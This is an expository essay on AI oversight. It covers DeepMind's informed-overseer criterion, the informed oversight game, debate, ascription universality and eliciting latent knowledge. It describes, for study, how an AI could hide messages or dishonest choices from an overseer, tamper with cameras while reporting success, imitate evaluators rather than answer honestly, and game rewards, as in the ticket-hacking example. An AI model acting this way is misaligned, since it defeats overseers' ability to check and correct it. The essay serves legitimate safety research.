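# Judging AI oversight against an overseer who knows what the AI knows

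## What the criterion says and why output alone is not enough

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. It arises because developers train these systems partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several model outputs they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. This method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the feedback may stop being reliable once models begin to surpass the people supervising them.

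Google DeepMind calls the problem amplified oversight. The name hints at the company's preferred remedy, which is to have AI help the overseer, the person who evaluates the output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defines amplified oversight as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. Such systems already exist in narrow domains. When the Go program AlphaGo first played its Move 37, even Go experts did not realise how good it was (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, 2025). If AlphaGo's training had depended on those experts rating each move on sight, their ratings would have steered it away from one of its best moves.

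### The two clauses

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out DeepMind's standard for good feedback when the person giving it cannot judge the work. Feedback on a superhuman AI's output should be "as good as could be achieved" by a human who "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". This is the informed-overseer criterion, and the hypothetical human is the informed judge. The criterion remains DeepMind's position, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still refers readers to the 2025 paper for the safety team's overall vision.

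The clause about reasons deals with missing information. The Go experts saw a stone on the board but not what AlphaGo had calculated about the position. "All" is a strong requirement because it includes reasons the AI could not put into words, such as a statistical pattern learned from a large body of data. Deciding what counts as one of an AI's reasons is also a hard problem.

The clause about reflection deals with how people use information they already have. Tired raters may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better. Raters also tend to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, which teaches models to flatter. A judge who knew every relevant fact could still make both errors. Breaking a hard question into easy ones does not always help either, because, as Shah and colleagues concede, people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. They suggest modeling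 the bias and correcting for it if this turns out to matter in practice.

No real person could meet either condition, but the criterion does not require anyone to, because it is a standard for the feedback. A lawyer who has followed almost none of the AI's reasoning still satisfies it if the lawyer's verdict is as good as the informed judge's would have been. The criterion is awkward to test because the informed judge, whose verdict sets the standard, does not exist.

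A lower standard, such as raters who are right nine times out of ten, is not enough, because training tends to push the AI towards the cases they get wrong. Specification gaming means doing well by the feedback or reward given without doing what the designers wanted. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI that a user asks to book cinema tickets, and that hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. A rater who sees only the confirmation for two good seats will approve, and the approval rewards the hacking. Such errors do not average out as random ones would. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

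### From everything the system does to one output

The criterion is a less ambitious version of a principle that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. They count an AI's behaviour as misaligned when it causes harm for intrinsic reasons (causes inside the AI system) that its designers would not endorse. Overseers could therefore rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Suppose an AI draws up a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks what they are. The AI either answers honestly, so the overseer learns of them, or decides to hide them. That decision is also inside the AI, so an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would see it too.

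This condition is sufficient but very demanding. Shah and colleagues call the approach tractable in principle but say they do not know whether it will work in practice. They consider possibilities ranging from a world in which methods like RLHF are largely enough to one in which nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system.

Amplified oversight is less ambitious than overseeing the whole system. The overseer only has to judge a single output, given the input that prompted it, as well as someone who knew what the AI knows. This doesn't require knowing everything the system contains or guaranteeing its future behavior.

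An unaided person may be unable to do even that. The paper's example is an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that such a contract achieves what the client wanted, so rating even one would be prohibitively expensive. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a human could quickly decide whether those lines are a flaw, given what the client wanted.

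In debate, the method DeepMind has concentrated on, two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. If one copy gives an answer that is not to the best of its knowledge, the other can say so and win. The hope is that debate reveals what the AIs know, while the human has the easier job of weighing the flaws they raise. Whether honesty is the winning strategy depends on the rules of the debate, and there are theorems about this.

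The contract example is more convincing about rejecting contracts than about accepting them, because a few bad lines are enough to show that a contract is flawed, but a few good lines can't show that it is sound. A human who approves the contract because the second AI raised no serious objection is assuming, without having checked, that the second AI would have found and reported a serious flaw.

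### The oversight game

Some of these difficulties remain even when the overseer is cleverer than the AI. *Informed oversight* (2016), by the LessWrong contributor jessicat, describes a game in which such an overseer fails.

In its general form, agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. Overseer B looks at the pair and gives it a score, B(x, y), and training pushes A towards outputs that score well. What B really cares about is some other quantity, U(x, y), the true value of the output. The game goes well if A cannot foresee any error in B's scoring. In symbols, for every output y that A might produce,

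E[ U(x, y) − B(x, y) | everything A knows ] = 0.

When this equation holds, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value, as far as A can tell, so an A that tries to maximize its score does what B wants. The equation fails if A knows something relevant to U that B does not. This can happen even if B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never had.

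The clearest example is a one-way function, which is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any string of data into a string of 256 bits. Call the function O, and suppose that B values y only if y = O(111s) for some secret string s, where 111s is s with three ones in front. A can comply almost instantly by picking an s and computing O(111s). B then receives 256 bits that look like noise. If s is 128 bits long, B would have to try up to 2^128 candidates (about 3 × 10^38) to find out whether a suitable s exists.

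If A outputs 256 random bits instead of doing this honestly, the string is almost certainly worthless to B, since at most one string in 2^128 has the right form. But B cannot tell random strings from honest ones, so on average B must give both the same score, and training on that score does not push A to comply. If random bits take even slightly less computation to produce, training favours them. A cleverer B would do no better, because A's advantage comes from knowing which s it started from, rather than from skill.

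(Two details need care. The string s must have a limited length, or practically every 256-bit string would have some s behind it. And "hard to reverse" is not quite enough for the argument. The outputs must also look random, which cryptographers generally assume of SHA-256.)

The same thing can happen with a Sudoku. A fills in part of a grid, and B values the result only if it belongs to a complete, valid solution. A works out a full solution and shows B part of it. B is the better solver and can produce its own solutions, but most of them differ from A's, so B can't learn from them whether A's partial grid can be completed. A partial grid that can't be completed scores just as well, as long as it breaks no visible rule. The example needs a puzzle with many solutions, because B would find the single solution to an ordinary newspaper Sudoku. The grid must also be so large that B can't simply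 complete the part A provides.

Both of these cases are easy to fix. B can announce that it will reward only outputs that come with a proof, which gives A good reason to supply one. In one case, A attaches s, and B applies the function once and compares. In the other, A attaches the completed grid, and B checks the rows, columns and boxes.

The repair fails if the hash example is reversed, so that B values strings that are *not* of the form O(111s) for any short s. A is meant to pick a string at random, but a dishonest A can pick a short s, compute O(111s) and present the result as random. An honest A has no short proof that its string is acceptable, since it would have to rule out every possible s. The s that a dishonest A used would be a short proof of its dishonesty, but only that A has it. jessicat gives a more concrete example in which B wants pictures of cats with no secret messages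 hidden in them. B cannot detect the messages, so it must give every cat picture the same score, and it either fails to reward clean pictures or also rewards the ones with messages.

A commenter on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* draws this distinction between outputs that an AI could prove good and outputs that could be proved bad but not good. The commenter adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, and that the problem can be framed as how to elicit the negative ones. This seems right, and most work people would want from a superhuman AI looks more like the cat pictures than the Sudoku. Examples include a long contract and a large program that might contain a back door.

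B might get the negative arguments in one of three ways. The first is to require A to choose its string by a provably random procedure. This deals with the reversed hash example but, as jessicat notes, does not seem to carry over to very different problems. The second is to reward A for revealing information about its action. According to the Arbital comment, an agent rewarded this way will, if it also chooses the action, choose actions about which there is a lot to reveal. The third is to let B see A's thought processes along with y. This would restore the equation above, because B would have all the information A has, but it would also require B to understand how A's mind works, which is most of the original problem.

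Asking A to explain itself is no substitute for a string s that B can check without trusting A, because A may offer a persuasive explanation in bad faith. Jain and colleagues found a similar problem with human raters who used an AI assistant to check facts. The raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence.

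Debate assigns the search for negative arguments to an opponent that is rewarded for finding them. In the hash example, a second copy of A has the same training but did not see A pick s, so if it sees only y, it can do no better than B. A debate can only bring out what at least one debater knows and is willing to say, so it matters a good deal whether the opponent sees A's working or only the result.

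DeepMind's situation is also less favourable than the game, where B is the stronger party and still fails. Shah and Farquhar describe the aim as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training.

The idea predates DeepMind's paper by nine years. The entry by jessicat, last edited in March 2016, refers readers to two posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one on adequate oversight and one on "the informed oversight problem". In Christiano's example from that period, someone asks an AI for an original painting. Nobody can tell from the canvas alone whether the work is original, because that depends on which other paintings went into it. If the AI consulted an external memory, the overseer can look up what it retrieved, but there may be nothing to look up if the AI memorised another artist's work during training.

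### What the criterion leaves out

An overseer who fully met the criterion would still miss some harms, because the AI did not foresee them either. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the fictional material in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. The harm would come from chemistry the AI did not foresee, so a judge who understood all of the AI's reasons would find nothing to object to. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, which they expect to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misalignment, and they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment. But they name the development of harmful technologies as one of two settings in which a mistake could be severe, which matters if the AI under oversight is doing scientific research.

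An AI can become misaligned even when it gets good feedback on its individual outputs. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns an unintended goal that fits its training data and acts on that goal when circumstances change. Shah and colleagues describe a coding AI that programmers reward according to how many of its changes they deploy. Its training is consistent with two goals, writing good code and getting changes deployed. With perfect reviewers, both goals would lead to the same code, since only good code would be deployed. The goals lead to different behaviour later, when the AI has more permissions and less oversight.

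An informed judge might catch this early, because a drive to get changes deployed would be among the reasons for the code. But some goals may become active only in certain contexts, and the informed judge of an output need not know about a goal that played no part in producing it. Informed oversight has this limit when it covers only one input and one output. DeepMind's paper accordingly assigns amplified oversight to specification gaming, and leaves goal misgeneralisation to work on choosing the situations in which to train the AI and on monitoring it afterwards.

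Shah and colleagues expect that even if amplified oversight succeeds, it will be too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model. They plan to have cheaper AI systems do most of the judging, though they expect these systems to be less accurate. A developer could therefore have a method that meets the criterion and still train and monitor its AI mostly with feedback that doesn't.

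## Deciding what counts as the AI's knowledge

The informed judge understands all of an AI's reasons for an output. We have to decide what counts as a reason before we can say whether a real overseer has done as well as that judge. A short list of reasons makes the criterion easy to meet but not very useful, while a long one may be impossible to check.

Shah and colleagues mention that software for helping banks decide on loans often proved to be biased against minority groups and rejected their applications disproportionately. Suppose an overseer has to judge one such system's decision to reject an application. How much the overseer needs to learn depends on whether the system's knowledge is defined as what it states, what it can answer when tested, what its behaviour implies, or everything its internals encode.

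### From what the AI says to what it encodes

If only the system's own statements count as its knowledge, the overseer's job is easy. When the system reports that the applicant's income is too low, the overseer checks the income. But a system that gives a misleading explanation, or none, would pass this check, because this definition excludes any reasons the system didn't state.

A broader definition also counts whatever the system can answer or recognise when tested. The system may not mention the applicant's neighbourhood, yet correctly state how often borrowers there default when asked. The overseer then has to think of the right questions and assume that the system isn't withholding anything.

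A still broader definition of the system's knowledge includes what its behaviour implies. An overseer can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's ethnicity. If the decision changes, ethnicity affected it, whatever reasons the system gives. People reason about animals in this way. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), which gives the bear example, defines an AI's beliefs as the probabilities that follow from its world model, the picture of cause and effect that guides its decisions. The paper then works out how much of that model an observer could recover from the AI's behaviour.

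An observer who knows what an AI has seen and done can infer less about its beliefs than one might hope, even if the AI is competent and always does what it thinks best. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one goes with good blood pressure and a good outcome. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good level. Two different world models fit everything the AI has seen and done so far. Under one, the new patients do well 20% of the time on A and 80% on B. Under the other, they do well 80% of the time on A and 40% on B. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, or which treatment it believes is better. The observations only show that the AI must believe B's advantage over A is between −40 and +80 percentage points, rather than anywhere from −100 to +100.

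Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. So the bank's overseer might establish that ethnicity changes the decision but still not know whether the system represents this as unfair.

DeepMind uses the broadest definition, which includes the AI's internals. Shah and colleagues define an intrinsic reason as any factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or in its training process. Their test case involves a probe, a small model that learns to read some fact from the AI's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). If a probe can detect a factor behind the output, that factor counts as a reason even when the AI can't put it into words. They compare this with a person's unconscious biases. If a loan officer marks down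 applicants with a certain accent without noticing, the accent is still a reason for the decisions, and an informed judge of those decisions would have to know about it.

Facts that exist only in the outside world don't count as the AI's knowledge. If an AI jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic.

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a good argument for including the training process, even though it is over by the time the AI produces an output. Hubinger imagines replacing an AI that deceives its programmers with a lookup table, which lists the output the AI would have given for each input. The table does no thinking, so a search for hidden beliefs would find none, but its outputs are just as harmful. Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to deploy a giant table, but he does expect that training could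 put harmful responses into an AI that does no planning itself, for instance when a powerful AI system trains a smaller one to reproduce its results.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case. Training rewards a stock-trading AI for profits and penalises it whenever someone catches it trading on inside information. This might produce an AI that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. An overseer who examined its beliefs would find no lie. The overseer would have to know which behaviour the training rewarded to understand why the AI made the trades.

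So under the broadest choice, an overseer must learn what the system's internals encode and how they came to be that way. This creates two difficulties, and DeepMind's paper resolves neither.

One difficulty is that "encode" has no natural limit. A sufficiently complex probe might work out an applicant's ethnicity from the name and address even though the loan system never did, so the probe's success would not show that the system knew it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this. Researchers often describe a neural network by mapping its internal states onto the steps of a simpler algorithm. If the maps can be of any complexity, then under reasonable assumptions researchers can map any network onto any algorithm, and the mapping explains nothing about the network. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear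 maps, which can compute little themselves. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and without that assumption Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The other difficulty is that an AI can encode a fact without using it. The criterion covers the reasons for an output, while the principle of informed oversight behind it covers everything the AI knew. Suppose the loan system approves an application, and its internals register that the applicant's documents are forged, but training never gave it a reason to act on forgeries. The forgery then played no part in the approval, but an overseer would obviously want to know about it. It seems safest to read the criterion as covering any fact the AI has that would change the informed judge's verdict, whether or not that fact influenced the output. This reading still excludes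 most of what a large model knows, such as chemistry.

### Ascription universality

In 2019 Paul Christiano tried to define precisely when an overseer knows everything that an AI knows. He called this property ascription universality and presented the definition as preliminary. Roughly, an overseer has the property if nobody could improve on the overseer's answers by learning what the AI believes, no matter how they learned it.

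The definition compares a question-answering system A with a computation C. A might be a person, a team with AI assistants, or a debate. C might be a neural network, or the whole process of training and using one. We can find out what A believes by asking it and taking its answer. C may not use any human language and may not be honest, so Christiano lists several ways of ascribing beliefs to it.

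One way to decide what C believes is to feed it questions in some suitable code and read its outputs as answers. Another is to assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out what it would have to believe for its outputs to make sense. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes Black will win a certain line of play, or that it has some general view of what a pawn is worth.

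The remaining method is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then in some sense C knows that 113,327 is prime. This is intuitive but hard to make exact, because 113,327 could not have been composite. Christiano says he isn't sure a precise version exists.

Rather than choose one of these methods, he requires A to be better informed than C under *any* reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C. Different methods might ascribe different beliefs even to the same person, and he doubts that there is a single answer to what someone "really" believes. His requirement avoids having to choose between narrow and broad notions of knowledge. It also deliberately favors C, which gets credit for anything a reasonable interpreter could find in it, while A gets credit only for what it says when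 asked.

Christiano gave up the obvious definition of "better informed", that A's beliefs are more accurate than C's on every question, because nobody could ever satisfy it. Even learning something true makes a person less accurate about some things. Suppose a die has landed on 2, and someone who can't see it learns that the number is even. Before learning this, they gave the claim "it is 4 or more" a probability of 1/2. Now the number could be 2, 4 or 6, so they raise the probability to 2/3. The claim is false, so learning a true and useful fact has made their belief about it less accurate.

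Christiano therefore defined a relation called dominance, which rests on trust. The overseer's beliefs dominate the AI's if, for every X and every Φ,

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

E1 represents the overseer's beliefs as an expected value for every quantity, and E2 represents the beliefs ascribed to the AI. E, without a number, represents the expectations of an observer deciding whether to trust the overseer. X is any quantity with a limited range, and Φ is any reasonably simple piece of information about what the overseer and the AI believe. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is the observer's guess at the overseer's estimate. When the two are always equal, the observer defers to the overseer completely, and learning about the AI's beliefs never gives the observer grounds to correct the overseer.

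For example, let X be 1 if a contract contains an unenforceable clause and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of X is the probability of such a clause. Suppose the overseer puts this probability at 0.9 and the AI puts it at 0.2. Dominance requires that an observer who learns both estimates also say 0.9. If the observer instead settles on 0.6 because of the AI's estimate, the observer evidently suspects that the AI has noticed something the overseer missed, and dominance fails.

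The condition also applies when the observer has only partial information. Suppose the observer learns only that the AI's estimate is 0.2, and on that basis thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the overseer's estimate is 0.9 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.1. The observer's estimate must then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

If dominance holds, rewarding the AI according to the overseer's estimates gives it good incentives from the observer's point of view, much as the equation in the oversight game did.

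No single overseer can dominate every possible computation, because some computations will always be more complex than it can handle. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the AI, and writes A[C] for the version that oversees a computation C. A family of such overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hopes that A[C] need only be slightly more powerful than C. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint. In a debate about a neural network, for instance, the debaters could see the network's weights and activations throughout its training.

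An overseer can be fully informed without understanding every piece of the AI or retracing its computation. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. A fitted line can be very useful, and fitting it is far easier than choosing the numbers by hand, but he thinks that the regression "probably doesn't know anything you don't". Someone who has the data and understands the method already has every reason there is to believe the result. An AI can therefore be a great help to its overseer without knowing anything the overseer doesn't.

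### Where the definition gives way

Dominance depends on who the observer is. If the observer knows any relevant fact that the overseer doesn't, the observer will sometimes have grounds to correct the overseer, and dominance fails. Christiano might regard a debate that he judges as universal, but he could say the same of a debate that Alice judges only if he believed that Alice knows everything he knows. A developer's engineers could therefore conclude that their oversight dominates their AI while an outside auditor concludes that it doesn't, both in good faith. Christiano sees this dependence as a defect of his approach. He would prefer a definition in terms of justified belief, but notes that philosophers have long worked on that idea without producing what he needs.

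An observer can also be wrong to trust the overseer. If the overseer's answers rest on false arguments that also convince the observer, the equation still holds. Christiano replies that people worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, and an overseer who dominates the AI removes that expectation. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because the observer has to keep trusting the overseer no matter what the observer learns about the overseer's and the AI's beliefs. This reply is fair, but it means that dominance gives a person grounds for confidence without guaranteeing that the confidence is correct.

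The word "reasonable" is harder to define. Christiano's guide is that a method of ascribing beliefs must not do the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will correctly say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to say that it knows the theorem, because whoever picked the question supplied all the knowledge. It is less clear whether a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob in it, knows that Bob is lying to Alice. The program contains the information in some form, but an interpreter would have to find the people among the atoms, and it is hard to say whether that counts as hard work. Christiano gives only examples, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues suggests why these may not be enough, since one can ascribe anything to a program if there are no limits on the interpreter.

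Limiting the interpreter to the AI's behaviour doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a combination of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions, competently or not. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, that doesn't reveal the goal. At least three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly. The agent might want to do what it does and be good at getting what it wants. It might want the exact opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it. Or it might want nothing and act by rote.

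A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse. The absurd explanations are among the simplest available, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a human being, with human goals and human biases, is more complicated. And if one takes the sensible account and reverses both the goal and the planner, the result is about equally simple. (They argue for this semi-formally, since how simple something is depends partly on the language used to describe it.)

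Their result concerns goals, but the same difficulty applies to beliefs. A chess program that gives up its queen may want to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or want to lose and believe that it doesn't. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about how rational the program is. Bellot and colleagues, for example, assume that the AI is competent. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, but they seldom notice because they mostly make the same ones.

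Inferring a single set of beliefs from an AI's behaviour requires an assumption that can't be derived from that behaviour. Christiano needs less, because his overseer only has to be better informed than every reasonable candidate set of beliefs, and he expects the crazier candidates to be easier to beat. But he still needs to say which candidates are reasonable, and he can't determine that from behaviour.

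### Reasons that have no short verbal form

Some reasons that an AI can't put into words are statistical patterns. Others, as Shah and colleagues point out, are concepts that one can learn from experience but that have no succinct description in natural language. They want oversight methods to take both into account "even if they cannot be made explicit". This is awkward because most of the methods they discuss, including debate, depend on AIs explaining themselves.

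An overseer can have all of the AI's data and still not know what the AI knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner and sends everything it records to a human operator. The scanner's output is a cloud of points that means nothing to a person, but the drone's AI can tell from it how large and how far away the objects are.

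Christiano imagined a stranger case, in which C searches through simple programs for one that predicts whether the stock market will rise, and finds one that works very well. The program fills in a large table of numbers according to mathematical rules, then reads the forecast off one corner. The rules make sense if each row and each column stands for a statement about the world, and each entry is the probability that both statements are true. But the program contains no labels, so nobody knows what the statements are. Since the forecasts are good, the rest of the table probably contains real information about the world. An overseer who knows everything that C knows would have to know that information too.

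Christiano hopes that the overseer could search for the labels. The right labelling would explain both why the table obeys its rules and why the forecasts come true, and a single explanation for both is more credible than two separate coincidences. He also hopes that finding the labels would not be much harder than finding the program was. He calls the discussion speculative, and says that he worries much more about opaque methods that simply work than about AIs that design other AIs. An overseer who understands an AI designer can learn from it why it trusts what it designed, whereas with an opaque method there may be no argument to learn.

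An overseer can partly account for a reason that can't be put into words by finding out how reliable it is. Suppose an AI flags a payment as fraudulent because of a faint pattern across hundreds of variables. If the overseer checks similar past flags and finds that 90% were right, the overseer can give this one its proper weight without understanding the pattern. But the informed judge could do better, because someone who understood the pattern might see that this payment is among the 10% flagged wrongly, and training tends to exploit those cases.

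### Asking the AI what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train an AI to tell the overseer what it knows, which would be a simpler approach. They define latent knowledge by example, as facts that an AI must have worked out but that people can't tell from what they observe.

In their example, an AI controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and the machinery is too complicated for the vault's owners to follow. The core of the AI is a predictor. Given some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highest. But some actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks perfect.

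If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must take the tampering into account somewhere. In that sense, the predictor knows about the tampering, and people would understand this fact at once if the AI told them.

So the developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and they hope it will still answer correctly in harder ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training might produce.

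A *direct translator* restates the predictor's model of the world in human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage. In training the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people. If the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still in the vault.

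Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If labellers get even one example wrong, the human simulator will reproduce the error and the direct translator won't, so the human simulator will score higher. Christiano and colleagues suggest remedies such as penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the labellers might be mistaken. More cameras would also help, but they don't want to rely on an arms race between sensors and an AI that searches for ways around them.

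None of this shows that real training would produce the human simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal if it finds even one plausible way the proposal could fail. The example does show that an AI can correctly answer every question people are able to check and still not be reporting what it knows. To tell the two reporters apart, a tester needs cases where the people who trained the AI would be wrong and the tester knows the truth. Experiments that try to extract knowledge from models depend on such cases.

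### Formal results since 2025

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in June 2026. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. An AI can always be honest, even though it can't always be right. But if it is sufficiently capable and has enough information to settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This is encouraging, because developers can't see an AI's beliefs but can often check whether its answers are true.

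Training may fail to produce honest answers to questions that nobody could check during training. If the evaluator makes errors in training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that does as well as possible by that evaluator's feedback is dishonest and gives the answers that the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest AI or one that imitates the evaluator, because the feedback favors neither. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. Even if all its training labels are right, it may have learned to predict what the human engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two answers differ when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

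The result for perfect feedback assumes that training does not favour any AI over another that performs equally well. Real training does favour some solutions, for reasons that researchers only partly understand, and developers can try to influence which ones. They can also give feedback on an AI's internals. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone, but it does not rule out these other approaches.

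It also requires an overseer who errs somewhere. If the overseer matched the informed judge in every situation, the overseer's best guess would be as good as the AI's, and an AI that imitated the overseer would give the same answers as an honest one. The danger is greatest for developers who can meet the criterion only on the cases they train on, which may be most developers, given what Shah and colleagues expect good oversight to cost.

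*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes using the evaluator's imperfection. During training, the model learns from evaluations of varying quality, each with an indication of how good the oversight was. After training, the developers ask it to act as it would under an ideal evaluator, hoping it will extend the trend beyond the best oversight it has seen. But the model might extrapolate either towards the truth, like the direct translator, or towards what a very careful person with the same blind spots would say, like the human simulator.

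Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same concepts, so that every question refers to something in the AI's model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu treated mismatched concepts as a central part of the problem. If the AI has no concept of a diamond, or of a camera being tampered with, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found conditions that guarantee one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, and their variables may be quite different. Each variable must account for the connection completely, so that once an agent knows its value, one observation carries no further information about the other. Alice wants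 to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

She can be sure if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine her variable. For example, any large region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine its temperature. Given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one region gives no further information about the motion of those in another.

The proof is short. Bob's variable must contain any information that both observations reveal, so it determines Alice's variable. For the converse, Bob could use either observation as his variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

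If Alice is the overseer and Bob is the AI, the overseer's concepts like temperature are functions of something in the AI's model, whatever form that model takes. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those functions, and it applies only to observations that the overseer and the AI predict equally well, which may be few if the AI predicts much better. The vault is a harder case because skilful tampering leaves no trace in the footage, so nobody can tell from the footage alone whether the camera has been tampered with. An overseer who has only the footage and one other source of evidence has no guarantee that the concept of tampering corresponds to anything in the AI's model.

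## Specifying the informed judge and how close the match must be

Even after deciding which of an AI's reasons count, a developer can't apply the criterion without knowing what score the informed judge would give. DeepMind's description doesn't specify who the judge is, whether learning the AI's reasons changes what the judge cares about, or when the judge stops reflecting.

### Whose judgement

Shah and colleagues seem to mean that the informed judge is the overseer, because they describe the one who understands and reflects as "that human", the same person who gives the feedback. On a literal reading, each overseer has their own informed judge, who is the same person after gaining that understanding and reflecting. The practical advantage of this reading is that the judge would still know things that the overseer knows and the AI doesn't, such as that the user who asked for a joke is at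 a funeral. A judge who knew only what the AI knew would approve the joke.

The drawback is that the standard then depends on whom the developer hires. Suppose a company asks an AI for an employment contract, and the draft forbids staff to join any competitor for five years. A company lawyer and a union lawyer could both understand exactly why the AI wrote that clause, reflect on it at length, and still rate it differently. Feedback that matched either rating would meet the standard.

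DeepMind's paper doesn't settle on one standard. It defines misalignment by the developers' intent in one place, by what "the designer/user" would endorse in another, and by what the client wanted in the example of the long legal contract. A written policy would narrow the choice. Shah and colleagues describe technical alignment as making an AI follow a policy its designers have in mind, such as treating all users with equal courtesy and neither preaching at them nor shallowly mirroring their beliefs. Two judges with different politics can often agree on whether a reply follows such a policy, even if they disagree about the policy itself. They may still disagree about what counts as preaching.

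### The ideal advisor

Philosophers have worked on a similar figure since at least the 1870s, to explain what makes something good for a person. The simplest theory is that a thing is good for people if they want it. This fails for someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Asking what the person would want if fully informed fixes this case, but still isn't quite right. An article co-written by the LessWrong contributor crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the start time would be good for them, but a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to, because they would already know it.

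Peter Railton (1986) therefore treated the informed person as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

The informed judge has to be an advisor in this sense too. Suppose an AI explains a tax rule to a beginner. The explanation is useless to a judge who already understands everything the AI does, so the judge has to rate it for the beginner. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows why this step is difficult. An advisor with an educated palate might love expensive wine but shouldn't recommend it to an actual self who can't taste the difference. To adjust the advice, the advisor needs some standard for what suits the other person. Telling the advisor to be benevolent would make a definition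 of well-being circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being. An overseer has an easier task than a philosopher defining well-being, since the overseer can use an ordinary understanding of what helps a beginner.

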